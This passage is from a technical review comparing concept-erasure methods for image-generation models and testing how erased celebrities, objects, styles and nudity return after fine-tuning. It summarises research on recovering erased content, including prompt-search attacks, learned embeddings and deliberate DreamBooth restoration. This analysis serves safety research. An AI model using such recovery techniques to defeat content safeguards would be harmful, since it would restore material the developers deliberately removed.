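Li and colleagues therefore filter the list. They first calculate an edit with no preservation, measure how far it would move each candidate word, and keep only the words that would move more than average. SPEED then adds variations of these words, shifted in directions to which W hardly responds, so that the variations keep nearly the same meaning. Finally, it holds the start-of-text token and the empty prompt exactly fixed, because image generation uses both whatever the user types.

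These choices matter more than the null space itself. Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style and used FID to measure how much images in the styles of four other painters changed. The basic null-space edit averaged 50.4, worse than UCE's 44.5 but better than MACE's 64.0. Holding the two fixed embeddings and filtering the list reduced the average to 38.0, and adding the variations reduced it to 29.4.

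Even an exact null space protects only the listed embeddings, so a preserved word can still change slightly when a new sentence alters its embedding.

Li and colleagues also repeated MACE's celebrity test, with 100 other celebrities to retain.

| Celebrities erased | Method | Erased faces still recognised (%) | Retained faces recognised (%) | Harmonic mean | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
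| 10 | UCE | 0.20 | 71.19 | 83.10 | 1.5 |
| 10 | MACE | 1.62 | 87.73 | 92.75 | 207 |
| 10 | SPEED | 1.81 | 89.09 | 93.42 | 3.8 |
| 100 | UCE | 0.00 | 20.92 | 34.60 | 2.1 |
| 100 | MACE | 4.80 | 80.20 | 87.06 | 1,736 |
| 100 | SPEED | 5.87 | 85.54 | 89.63 | 5.0 |

This separately confirms that UCE fails when erasing 100 celebrities and MACE does not. SPEED also succeeds, and it has no training stage, so UCE's failure came from how it handles preservation, not from the lack of training.

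SPEED's lead over MACE is small. Lu and colleagues reported 89.78 for MACE with 100 celebrities, almost exactly SPEED's score here, so the two probably perform about equally well on this task.

The difference in run time is much larger. MACE took 29 minutes, or about 17 seconds per person, while SPEED took five seconds in total. In the retest on 33 concepts, MACE needed 137 minutes for one celebrity, so Li and colleagues' 29-minute figure probably leaves out some of the time spent generating images and masks, which would widen the gap.

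SPEED also does much less damage than MACE to related characters. After erasing Snoopy, Li and colleagues compared images of Mickey Mouse with those from the original model, and the FID was 106 for MACE, 24.9 for UCE and 23.4 for SPEED. MACE removed Snoopy more thoroughly, with a CLIP score of 20.9 against SPEED's 23.5 and the original model's 28.5. Li and colleagues argue that once the character is gone, pushing the score lower only harms other concepts.

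### CASE: building the edit from attention activations

SPEED, like UCE, computes its edit from text embeddings. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* that text embeddings miss much of how a concept appears during generation. A prompt's embeddings stay the same throughout denoising, but the output of each cross-attention layer also depends on the developing image. Their method, CASE, builds its edit from these outputs, which are called activations.

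They first tested whether activations capture a concept better than text embeddings do. From six short prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by a name, they found the main directions in the text embeddings and, separately, in the activations. They then trained a simple classifier on each set of directions to detect the concept, and tested both classifiers on more varied prompts. The classifier using activations detected about five times as many of the prompts that contained the concept. This measure, recall, ignores false alarms, so the performance of the edit itself is better evidence.

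To build the edit, CASE runs each prompt from 10 random starting points for 10 denoising steps. It records every layer's activations, averages them over the image, and finds the directions that account for 95 per cent of their variation. Let P_F be the projection onto the directions of the concept to forget, and P_R the projection onto the directions of the concepts to retain. CASE multiplies the layer's key and value projections by

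E = I − P_F(I − P_R)

where I is the identity matrix. If a vector lies entirely in the retained directions, (I − P_R) turns it into zero and E leaves it unchanged. If it lies in the forgotten directions and at right angles to the retained ones, E removes it.

CASE edits the output side of the projection, changing the key or value it produces, with a different E for each layer. UCE, MACE and SPEED edit the input side, changing how the projection transforms a word embedding. The reasoning behind CASE fits the values well, because an activation is a weighted average of values, but it fits the keys less well. The layer compares keys with queries, and nothing ensures that a direction means the same thing in a key as in a value.

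Saemi Moon and colleagues compare CASE with seven other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using prompts from the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. Moon and Dongwoo Kim, who both helped develop CASE, also worked on that benchmark.

| Erased concepts | Measure (%) | Original | MACE | UCE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' styles | Images still showing the concept | 65.5 | 18.9 | 37.2 | 20.7 |
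| | Other concepts preserved | 63.6 | 45.4 | 14.0 | 60.1 |
| Characters | Images still showing the concept | 85.5 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| | Other concepts preserved | 66.3 | 33.7 | 48.2 | 59.8 |
| Celebrities | Images still showing the concept | 68.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| | Other concepts preserved | 62.1 | 34.1 | 47.4 | 60.7 |
| Nudity | Images still showing the concept | 37.7 | 6.0 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
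| | Other concepts preserved | 60.9 | 13.3 | 57.1 | 40.2 |

CASE preserved more than MACE in all four categories. MACE erased more thoroughly in three, including celebrities, where CASE still produced a recognisable face in a tenth of the images and MACE almost never did. Someone who must guarantee that a model will not depict a particular person would prefer MACE here, or UCE, which erased almost as well and preserved more.

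The preservation scores for the first three categories also favour CASE. They measure how well each model draws the nine other concepts in the same category, and CASE uses the prompts for those same nine concepts to decide what to retain.

The nudity test is a fairer comparison because CASE had no list of concepts to retain, and its related words were chosen by CLIP similarity. CASE still erased more than MACE and preserved three times as many related words, though fewer than UCE did.

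CASE also resisted most attacks on the nudity erasure better than MACE did. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for prompts that recover the concept, succeeded 83 per cent of the time against MACE and 35 per cent against CASE. Another attack, which learns a new embedding for the erased concept, succeeded 79 per cent of the time against MACE and 23 per cent against CASE. These results weaken the argument that erasure needs gradient training to be robust.

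Another experiment in the paper erased up to 100 artists' styles at once, without a list of concepts to retain. CASE had the largest gap between retained and erased styles at every number of artists tested. Like SPEED's celebrity results, this suggests that closed-form methods can handle many concepts.

CASE requires more computation than a purely text-based edit. To erase one character, it records activations for 6 prompts about the target and 54 about other characters. It runs each prompt from 10 starting points for 10 steps each, a total of 6,000 denoising steps, which is the same as generating 120 images at 50 steps each. CASE needs no gradients or masks, but its main results don't include run times to compare with MACE's.

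### From cross-attention to joint attention

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same text embeddings at every timestep. The developer can therefore list the projection's inputs in advance and solve for the outputs they should produce, which makes the closed-form edits of UCE, MACE and SPEED possible.

In transformer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, text and image tokens attend to each other in the same layers, and each layer updates both. By the tenth layer, the vector for "airplane" contains information about the developing image. It therefore changes with the random starting noise and the timestep, so there is no single fixed embedding to put into the formula.

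The exception is the initial text-conditioning projection, which converts the text encoder's output to the size the transformer uses. In FLUX.1, this is a single linear layer that maps each 4,096-dimensional vector from the T5 encoder to 3,072 dimensions. Its inputs depend only on the prompt, so it is the natural place for a closed-form edit.

To edit this layer, the developer has to change only one matrix instead of 32, and 4,096 dimensions leave a null-space method much more room than 768. But an edit there changes everything the later layers do with a word, so the developer can no longer treat keys and values separately or edit only some layers.

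The text encoder causes further difficulties. T5 spreads traces of the concept to the words before it as well as after it, so an edit to the surrounding words has more to correct. T5 also has no equivalent of CLIP's constant start-of-text token, which SPEED holds fixed. Both FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also receive a separate CLIP summary of the whole prompt, which bypasses the text projection. Carter mentions having to adapt TRACE's closed-form step to an additional embedding in FLUX, probably this CLIP summary.

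The training stages vary in how easily they transfer to other architectures. MACE's loss relies on attention maps, and in diffusion transformers the amount of attention a token receives doesn't reliably indicate its importance. RealEra's loss compares only the model's final predictions, so in principle it should work with any architecture, although Liu and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

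CASE has an advantage in these models because it records activations while the model is running, so it does not need to know a layer's inputs in advance. Moon and colleagues erased cartoon and film characters from SDXL, which still has a U-Net, and from FLUX.1-dev. In both models, the characters appeared nearly as often after an edit based on text embeddings as before it, over much of the range of settings. The activation-based edit suppressed them far more and preserved other characters comparatively well, even without a list of what to retain.

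That comparison covers only one category of concept and does not include MACE. The other evidence from transformers is even more limited. Li and colleagues illustrate SPEED on Stable Diffusion 3 with sample images, but its scores against MACE come from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

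## How much returns after later fine-tuning

All the comparisons so far tested models right after erasure. Users often train a downloaded model further, and this downstream fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even when none of the new training images show it.

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) calls this return concept resurgence. The study is the most useful for judging hybrid erasure because it tests MACE in the same way as the single-stage methods UCE and ESD. MACE regained more than UCE but less than ESD. When models with 100 celebrities erased were fine-tuned on pictures of other people, the share of images in which a face detector recognised the erased celebrities rose from 4 to 39 per cent for MACE, from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent for UCE, and from 14 to 95 per cent for ESD.

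### Seven methods and four tasks

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested seven methods. Besides UCE and MACE, there were five that rely on gradient training: ESD, SDD, EraseDiff, SalUn and SHS. They applied them to four tasks, mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

- For celebrities, they reused Lu and colleagues' 100 names, prompts and face detector.
- For a copyrighted character, they erased Iron Man and asked a vision-language model whether he was in the picture.
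- For objects, they erased automobiles, ships and birds from a single model and had CLIP classify images made from those names and their synonyms.
- For unsafe content, they erased self-harm, hate, violence and harassment. They tested with I2P prompts that had led Q16 to flag at least 70 per cent of the sample images.

They then usually fine-tuned each erased model with LoRA for 1,000 steps. The new images came from the same broad category but left out the erased concept. The celebrity set had 250 images, 25 each of ten other people, including Amy Winehouse and Jimmy Carter. The object set had only 40, of things such as trout, roses and lobsters. For the model with Iron Man erased, they used other characters, such as Gandalf and Luigi. For the models with unsafe content erased, they used I2P prompts whose images Q16 had never flagged.

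The table gives the percentage of test images that showed the erased concept, before and after this training.

| Task | | UCE | MACE | ESD | SDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 celebrities | Before | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 4.2 ± 0.4 | 14.4 ± 1.1 | 55.6 ± 20.3 |
| | After | 0.4 ± 0.2 | 39.1 ± 4.3 | 95.0 ± 0.7 | 96.5 ± 0.8 |
| Iron Man | Before | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 10.0 ± 10.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| | After | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 26.7 ± 16.7 | 10.0 ± 6.7 | 10.0 ± 3.3 |
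| Three objects | Before | 2.3 ± 0.0 | 4.5 ± 0.5 | 19.2 ± 3.2 | 0.0 ± 0.7 |
| | After | 3.0 ± 2.0 | 3.3 ± 0.3 | 99.0 ± 0.8 | 35.5 ± 7.3 |
| Unsafe content | Before | 64.9 ± 1.0 | 27.5 ± 5.8 | 54.7 ± 7.3 | – |
| | After | 67.0 ± 1.3 | 31.9 ± 4.2 | 84.0 ± 2.4 | – |

SDD has no result for unsafe content because the erasure left its model unable to draw anything properly.

### Where MACE's erasure gave way

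Suriyakumar and colleagues write that MACE showed modest resurgence on all four tasks. Their figures clearly support resurgence only on the celebrity task, where "modest" understates it. If the original model's 96.5 per cent recognition rate is the baseline, fine-tuning restored 38 per cent of the recognition that erasure had removed from MACE's model, compared with 98 per cent for ESD's.

Fine-tuning on forty images did not bring back the objects MACE had erased. Their recognition rate fell slightly, from 4.5 to 3.3 per cent. With ESD, fine-tuning on the same images raised recognition from 19 to 99 per cent.

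The rise on unsafe content, from 27.5 to 31.9 per cent, is within the margin of error of the first figure. The Iron Man result is harder to judge because MACE's rate more than doubled, but the error ranges overlap heavily. Every percentage in that row is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each probably comes from about 30 images. In that case, MACE's rise is from three pictures of Iron Man to eight.

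Later fine-tuning barely changed UCE's results on any task, but for unsafe content this is very weak evidence that its edits last. The test prompts were chosen because they usually produce images that Q16 flags, and UCE's model still produced such images 65 per cent of the time before any fine-tuning, so there was hardly any erased content to return. The results for celebrities and objects are much better evidence, because UCE had removed nearly everything there.

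The error ranges come from three random seeds, which seem to apply to the test images. If so, the ranges don't include variation between fine-tuning runs, and the true uncertainty is larger.

### How little training it takes

Suriyakumar and colleagues also varied the amount of fine-tuning for MACE, this time with ten celebrities erased, and found that resurgence increased with both steps and images. Fine-tuning for 20 steps on the usual 250 images produced 12 per cent resurgence, and fine-tuning for the usual 1,000 steps on 50 images produced 16 per cent.

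Twenty steps is far fewer than a hobbyist would normally use to teach a model a new face. If ten erased celebrities return about as readily as a hundred, the first 20 steps account for nearly a third of the return after 1,000 steps. A developer therefore can't assume that light fine-tuning is safe.

Suriyakumar and colleagues erased 1, 5, 10 and 100 celebrities, and 1, 3 and 5 objects. Resurgence grew sharply with the number of erased concepts for ESD, but not for the other six methods, including MACE. Erasing a single celebrity with MACE therefore gives no more protection against resurgence than erasing a long list.

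The same comparison was not possible for copyrighted characters because erasing more than one badly damaged the characters that were supposed to stay.

For ESD, changing the cross-attention layers during erasure reduced resurgence, and changing all the weights reduced it a little further.

### Erased objects in other people's pictures

An erased concept can also return when the prompt doesn't mention it. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased automobiles from a model with MACE and then fine-tuned it. When they entered the prompt "A photo of an airplane", the model generated an automobile.

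Across 2,000 prompts for objects the model was meant to keep, few images contained an erased object after fine-tuning but not before. For MACE, the rate was 0.3 per cent (six images) with three objects erased and 0.4 per cent (eight images) with five. For UCE, the rates were 0.37 and 0.03 per cent.

These counts probably don't measure resurgence. ESD produced almost none of these images, even though its erased objects came back almost completely when the prompt named them. An ordinary model may also occasionally put a vehicle beside an airplane, and CLIP sometimes misclassifies images. Running the same prompts through a fine-tuned model with nothing erased would show how many of the six to eight images to expect without erasure.

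### Was the comparison fair?

Suriyakumar and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on most of the erased models. For UCE, they trained all the weights, because LoRA had restored none of its erased concepts and they wanted to see whether a heavier intervention would. They also tried training only UCE's cross-attention layers. In both cases, recognition stayed below 0.5% with 5, 10 or 100 celebrities erased, so the difference in fine-tuning doesn't explain UCE's advantage.

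Damage to the model is a more serious worry, though it can't account for the whole result. In the tests of SPEED described earlier, UCE left only 21 per cent of other celebrities recognisable after erasing 100. This may make UCE look better than it is at 100 names, because a model that can hardly draw any famous face will also seem very good at not drawing the erased ones. But UCE was just as stable with five celebrities erased, and with ten erased the model could still draw most of the others.

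Suriyakumar and colleagues generated the celebrity images used for fine-tuning, but they don't name the model that made them in their description of the data. If it was the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the erased model was learning to imitate its own output from before the erasure, which could pull it back towards its old behaviour in general. Someone who fine-tunes on photographs of their own dog would not be training on the model's earlier output, so the 39 per cent might also overstate what ordinary users would see.

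The supposedly unrelated images were also close to the erased concepts. The ten people in the fine-tuning set were celebrities from Lu and colleagues' lists, and one of the training captions, "A portrait of" followed by a name, is also the test prompt for the erased people. For Iron Man, the training and test prompts use the same five templates. The experiment therefore shows the effect of fine-tuning on closely related concepts with the same prompt wording, and is weaker evidence about fine-tuning on subjects such as landscapes or furniture.

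*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) compared MACE's merged models with the standard Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found changes only in the 32 key and value projections, the same matrices that UCE changes. Suriyakumar and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that MACE also updates the rest of the model with LoRA, which would make it a much broader change than UCE and confound a comparison of the two. They probably ran the standard version of MACE anyway, since their 4.2 per cent before fine-tuning almost exactly matches the 4.3 per cent that Lu and colleagues reported.

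A bigger gap is that the results include MACE only for Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it fell between ESD and UCE, so it is unknown whether it would do so again on version 2.1. The two single-stage methods, ESD and UCE, differed in much the same way on version 2.1 as on 1.4. Recognition of erased celebrities rose from 29 to 93 per cent for ESD and from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent for UCE. On unsafe content, ESD went from 16 to 78 per cent and UCE from 65 to 72.

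### Ten concepts in a row

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) report a second set of results for MACE in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They also started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but fine-tuned each erased model on ten concepts in turn, with 50 images of each, and tested it along the way. For a model with golf balls erased, the ten concepts ranged from golf clubs and tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards.

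The fine-tuning images came from Stable Diffusion 3, so the erased model was not learning from its own pre-erasure outputs. A classifier removed any image that contained the erased concept, since a picture of a golf tee can easily include a golf ball.

The table shows the percentage of test images in which a classifier found the erased concept, before fine-tuning and after all ten concepts.

| Erased concept | Original model | UCE | MACE | ESD |
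|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98 | 1 → 11 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 54 |
| Dog | 100 | 0 → 5 | 28 → 49 | 18 → 100 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 0 → 2 | 3 → 24 | 0 → 39 |
| Brad Pitt | 68 | 4 → 24 | 4 → 33 | 3 → 54 |
| Angelina Jolie | 92 | 34 → 36 | 28 → 32 | 8 → 52 |
| Lionel Messi | 71 | 24 → 36 | 28 → 38 | 8 → 55 |
| Nudity | 95 | – | 16 → 70 | 24 → 73 |

Over the six concepts that all three methods erased, the average rise was 8.5 percentage points for UCE, 17 for MACE and 53 for ESD. The order is the same as in Suriyakumar and colleagues' celebrity test, but the gap between MACE and UCE is much narrower here, and there is no real difference between them for Angelina Jolie and Lionel Messi. The golf ball figures are based on 100 images each, and if the others are too, changes of a few points could be due to chance.

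UCE also looks less secure in George and colleagues' tests. The figure for Brad Pitt rose from 4 to 24 per cent, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues found almost no return of any celebrity. The figure for Van Gogh's style rose from 31 to 53 per cent with UCE, but George and colleagues did not test that style with MACE.

The return was often uneven. Under MACE, the rate for dogs fell from 28 to 17 per cent over the first seven concepts, then rose to 49 over the last three. For Brad Pitt, it was 10 per cent after seven concepts and 33 after ten. *The Illusion of Unlearning* describes the order of the concepts in two contradictory ways. One passage puts them in ascending order of similarity to the erased concept, which would leave the closest until last. Another puts them in ascending order of semantic distance, which would leave the most remote until last. Depending on which is correct, either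 the erasure lasted until the training images came close to the erased concept, or dogs returned after training on concepts that had little connection to them.

### A threshold that hides the return of nudity

George and colleagues also give each method a revival point, the number of concepts after which they consider the erased concept to have returned. They count it as returned when the classifier detects it in at least 30 per cent of images and the images' CLIP score is within 0.02 of the original model's. By this standard, the concept returned under MACE in only one of the seven cases, dogs, after nine concepts.

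The standard fails badly for nudity. The classifier found nudity in 16 per cent of the MACE model's images before fine-tuning and in 68 per cent after the first four concepts. MACE still counts as resistant because its CLIP score rose only from 0.22 to 0.23, compared with 0.32 for the original model. The low score means that the images matched their prompts poorly, but most of them contained nudity.

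This result is far worse for MACE than Suriyakumar and colleagues' result for unsafe content, which rose by only four points. They erased violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, and measured them with Q16, while this test erased nudity, so neither result can replace the other. But nudity is what developers most often try to remove, and in this test MACE ended up almost level with ESD.

A later paper, *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), overstates George and colleagues' findings when it says that fine-tuning consistently revives erased content across all the methods they examined. After fine-tuning, the rate for golf balls stayed below 16 per cent under UCE and MACE, and reached only 4 per cent under Receler, which trains small adapters using adversarial prompts. Receler's result also shows that a method can use gradient training and still resist fine-tuning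 on some concepts, although its nudity rate rose from 0 to 61 per cent.

### Four pictures of a dog

Both of these studies fine-tuned on dozens or hundreds of images, many of them related to the erased concept. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned more as a hobbyist would. They erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained the model to draw one particular dog, using four pictures and 200 steps.

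They did this with DreamBooth, Custom Diffusion and LoRA. DreamBooth ties a new subject to a rare word by training on a few images of it. Custom Diffusion does much the same but limits which weights it changes. They did not test MACE, so the figures below compare only the two single-stage methods. The figures are again the percentage of prompts that produced the erased concept.

| Erased concept | Method | Before | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
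|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | UCE | 8 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| | ESD | 2 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| Nudity | UCE | 28 | 54 | 53 | 58 |
| | ESD | 44 | 50 | 57 | 34 |
| Van Gogh | UCE | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| | ESD | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

DreamBooth fine-tuning again brings guns back slightly after UCE and much more after ESD. With LoRA and Custom Diffusion, the two erasure methods give similar results. The near-total failure of ESD's erasure in the other studies may therefore depend on longer training or more closely related images.

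The order reverses for nudity. UCE's nudity rate roughly doubled under all three kinds of fine-tuning, while ESD's changed less and even fell under Custom Diffusion. When UCE partly suppresses unsafe content, fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog can undo much of the suppression. Suriyakumar and colleagues' unsafe-content test could not examine this case because UCE had erased so little there.

The nudity rates are probably too high, because Li and colleagues count an image as a failure if the detector finds exposed feet, armpits or a belly. They use the same criterion before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't explain the rise.

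Forget-Me-Not, the method most similar to MACE's second stage, was among the weakest in this comparison. It had erased both nudity and guns poorly to begin with. After DreamBooth fine-tuning, its nudity rate rose from 52 to 83 per cent, while its gun rate rose only from 26 to 30 per cent.

### Bringing a concept back on purpose

Someone can also fine-tune a model specifically to restore an erased concept. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried this on UCE and ESD but, again, not on MACE. They erased ten objects, such as a church and a parachute, and attacked each erased model in two ways. The first attack used DreamBooth to fine-tune the model on pictures of the erased object. The second, ESD-Attack, reversed ESD's training so that the concept's name would again steer the image towards the concept.

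| Erased with | Before attack (%) | After ESD-Attack (%) | After DreamBooth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |
| ESD | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |

Reversing ESD's training completely restored the objects it had erased, judging by the original model's score of 74.9 per cent. UCE's edits held up better against that attack but worse against DreamBooth. Restoring one object, a cassette player, took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

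These attacks measure something different from the tests with unrelated images. A model can learn to draw churches from pictures of them whether or not it still has some trace of the concept, and Liu and Zhang did not compare their results with a model that never knew it. ESD-Attack needs no pictures, so it could be better evidence that something survived the erasure. But it is unclear from the formula whether the predictions it amplifies come from the erased model or the original one. If they come from the original, the attack is only copying the concept back in.

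How much of a concept returns after UCE erases it depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. When Suriyakumar and colleagues trained on other people and things, UCE's erasures of celebrities and objects barely changed, but training aimed at the erased objects restored about half of them or more.

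## Explanations for the difference in stability

After the models were fine-tuned on pictures of other people, a face detector recognised more than a third of the celebrities erased with MACE and almost none of those erased with UCE. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest two reasons: UCE directly edits how the model processes the celebrity's name, and the two methods supposedly change different weights. Another possible reason is that UCE damages the model so badly that few faces are left to recover.

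### A direct edit or a trained adapter

UCE's formula gives the name a new key and value, so the model processes "Bill Clinton" as "a person". MACE applies its formula only to the surrounding words and erases the name with an adapter trained for 50 steps. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture, without testing it directly, that UCE's direct mapping makes it the stronger edit and that relying on fine-tuning to erase the name makes MACE less stable.

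The results for other methods fit the conjecture. For all five methods that rely on gradient training, 69 to 97 per cent of the erased celebrity faces were recognisable after fine-tuning. One of them, EraseDiff, went from no recognisable faces before fine-tuning to 69 per cent after it. Thorough initial erasure alone therefore can't explain UCE's stability.

MACE's results for objects are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Adapters handle the names of objects too, but fine-tuning on forty images did not bring the objects back, even though fine-tuning on the same images almost completely restored objects erased with ESD.

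The training settings may explain this difference. Lu and colleagues train the adapters for objects and celebrities for 50 steps, but the learning rate for objects is 0.00001, a tenth of the rate for celebrities. The object adapters therefore probably change the weights much less, so the closed-form edit does more of the erasing. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they used the same settings. If closed-form edits last and fine-tuned ones do not, objects erased with MACE should be more stable than celebrities.

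It is unclear whether losing the adapters' effect could fully explain why the erased celebrities became recognisable again. In Lu and colleagues' main ablation, the detector recognised 68 per cent of the erased faces after the closed-form edit alone and 4 per cent after the full method. The later rise to 39 per cent is within that range, so fine-tuning could have caused it by undoing part of the adapters' effect.

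But after a single training step on the value adapters, the detector recognised only 15 per cent. If that is closer to what the edit achieves in the full method, the adapters contributed about 11 percentage points. In that case, because fine-tuning restored 35 points, it must also have undone part of the closed-form edit.

### What fine-tuning has to restore

The mathematics of gradient training suggests a more specific reason why UCE's edits might last. Let x_n be the embedding of the nth word in the fine-tuning captions, and δ_n the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's value. The gradient for the value projection W_v is then Σ_n δ_n x_nᵀ. One training step of size η changes the value of an erased name with embedding c by

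−η Σ_n δ_n (x_nᵀ c)

The erased name's value therefore shifts with the values of the training words, and it shifts more the closer its embedding is to theirs. Training on "A portrait of Amy Winehouse" produces shifts that help the model draw Amy Winehouse. There is no particular reason for these shifts to contain the features of Bill Clinton's face, so they are unlikely to turn "a person" back into Bill Clinton. The optimisers used in practice rescale each step, so the formula is only approximate.

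Fine-tuning may have much less to restore after MACE. MACE's loss lowers the attention the name receives and trains the values only indirectly, so the name's value may still contain much of Clinton's face. Fine-tuning on portraits of other celebrities encourages the model to attend to names. If names have similar embeddings, a change to the keys that increases attention to "Winehouse" would also increase attention to "Clinton", and this general increase could be enough to bring back his face.

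This is an inference from the formulas, but it would be easy to test without fine-tuning. A researcher could take a model erased with MACE and add a constant to the attention scores of the erased name. If the face reappeared, that would mean the values still contained it.

The comparison also casts doubt on residual information as the main reason celebrities return. MACE's first stage is meant to remove traces of the concept from the surrounding words, while UCE has no separate step for this. If those traces were bringing the faces back, UCE should be less stable than MACE.

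UCE's edits should be much less stable when the new training images show the erased concept, because they supply the missing features. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), 100 steps of LoRA training on images in Van Gogh's style restored the style in more than 80% of the UCE model's images.

The argument about names may not explain every case of resurgence under UCE. Li and colleagues erased guns with UCE, then attacked the model by searching for prompts that would make it generate them. The attack succeeded 36 per cent of the time before DreamBooth fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog and 48 per cent afterwards. Such an attack can use words that UCE did not edit, so this rise could have occurred without the model recovering the meaning of "gun".

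*The Illusion of Unlearning* provides mixed evidence. George and colleagues erased one concept from each model and mapped it to a general concept under both methods, such as "outdoor activity" for golf balls. Fine-tuning raised recognition of dogs and Pikachu by 21 percentage points each under MACE, but by only 5 and 2 points under UCE. For the three celebrities, recognition rose by an average of 14 points under MACE and 11 under UCE. If directly editing the name fully explained the difference, the gap should be at least as wide for celebrities, who are closely tied to their names.

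### Which weights the methods change

Suriyakumar and colleagues' other explanation is that UCE changes only cross-attention weights, whereas MACE also uses LoRA to train the rest of the model. The claim about MACE contradicts both Lu and colleagues' paper and the instructions released with their code, which describe tuning only the cross-attention matrices that process the prompt.

In the released models, MACE changes the same 32 matrices as UCE, so the location of the changed weights cannot explain why UCE is more stable.

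Suriyakumar and colleagues ran two sets of tests on the choice of weights, but neither included MACE. In one, mentioned earlier, ESD's erasures of a single celebrity and of Iron Man lasted better when ESD had trained the cross-attention layers.

In the other, they used the same UCE edit and varied which weights the later fine-tuning could change. The table shows the percentage of images in which the detector recognised an erased celebrity.

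| Celebrities erased with UCE | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning cross-attention only | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

These differences are tiny. If the tests with five and ten celebrities used 250 images each, as Lu and colleagues' tests did, 0.4 per cent is one image.

Fine-tuning the cross-attention layers did not undo UCE's edit, so the edit does not last merely because later training misses the edited weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues take this result as a sign that UCE may be robust because its edit is confined to those layers. To show that the location protects the edit, they would have to compare it with a similar edit in other layers.

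Their results for ESD suggest that the location of the changes in the model does not by itself explain the difference in stability. They write that erasure in their main experiments mostly changed cross-attention layers. This presumably applies to ESD, but fine-tuning still brought back nearly all the celebrities erased with it.

The rank of the edits doesn't explain UCE's stability either. One LoRA adapter can exactly reverse another of the same rank, so MACE's low-rank adapters might be easy to cancel. UCE's edit for 100 names can have a much higher rank, which a small adapter could not reverse exactly. But fine-tuning all the weights has no such limit, and it still failed to bring the faces back.

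Which weights ESD trains seems to affect how long its erasures last. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, when ESD had trained the weights outside cross-attention, golf balls returned after only 50 fine-tuning images and Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth checkpoint. When ESD had trained only the cross-attention layers, golf balls returned at the fourth checkpoint and Van Gogh's style did not return.

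The paper attributes the difference in stability to ordinary fine-tuning, which updates the same weights outside cross-attention and so can directly reverse the erasure. This explanation is incomplete because fine-tuning a whole U-Net also updates its cross-attention layers.

The paper's explanation for golf balls is more useful for comparing UCE and MACE. Changing cross-attention breaks the link between a word and its image, but other parts of the network still encode what the object looks like. Later training only has to repair the link to bring the object back. This applies to both UCE and MACE, so the difference in their stability must come from how each one breaks the link.

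The paper's own UCE results help little with that comparison because the erasure had failed before any fine-tuning. At that point, its UCE model still produced golf balls in 80 per cent of images, compared with 1 per cent in *The Illusion of Unlearning*.

### Whether UCE's damage hides the return

Lu and colleagues found that UCE's ability to preserve other celebrities fell rapidly once it had erased more than ten. A model edited with UCE might therefore fail to generate the erased celebrities after fine-tuning only because it can hardly generate any celebrity.

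Suriyakumar and colleagues write that they focused on settings in which the models remained useful after erasure, noting that a model producing only random noise would otherwise appear to erase perfectly. They also measured recognition of the retained celebrities, but their results tables include only the figures for the erased ones, so the tables don't show how much damage UCE did in this experiment.

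In the tests of SPEED, UCE's model could draw 21 per cent of the other celebrities recognisably after 100 erasures, and MACE's could draw 80 per cent. If damage reduced the return of erased faces in the same proportion, MACE's rise of 35 points would correspond to a rise of roughly 9 points for UCE, but UCE's actual rise was 0.3 points.

The difference in damage was much smaller when ten celebrities were erased, with UCE preserving 71 per cent of the other celebrities and MACE 88 per cent. Adjusted for this difference, MACE's 12 per cent resurgence after only 20 steps would correspond to about 10 per cent for UCE, but recognition of the erased celebrities under UCE stayed at or below 0.4 per cent.

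This estimate combines figures from different experiments, and damage may not reduce resurgence proportionally. But damage would have to reduce resurgence far more than proportionally to explain UCE's results.

Liu and Zhang also give a reason to doubt that UCE's edits are always destructive. DreamBooth easily restored objects that UCE had erased, which they attribute to UCE's moderate weight changes. However, they erased objects, so this doesn't rule out severe damage in a model with 100 celebrities erased.

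A better test would be to measure how recognisable the retained celebrities are after fine-tuning. If their faces became recognisable again in the UCE model while the erased faces did not, a general inability to generate celebrities' faces could no longer explain the result.

### A linear model of resurgence

Suriyakumar and colleagues also try to explain mathematically why erased concepts return at all. They use a diffusion model simple enough to solve, with no prompts or cross-attention layers, in which a single matrix W predicts the noise. Its input is

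x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) ε

where x₀ is a clean image from the fine-tuning data and ε is random noise. A smaller α_t means a noisier input. Training minimises the average of ‖W x_t − ε‖², which they call L_t.

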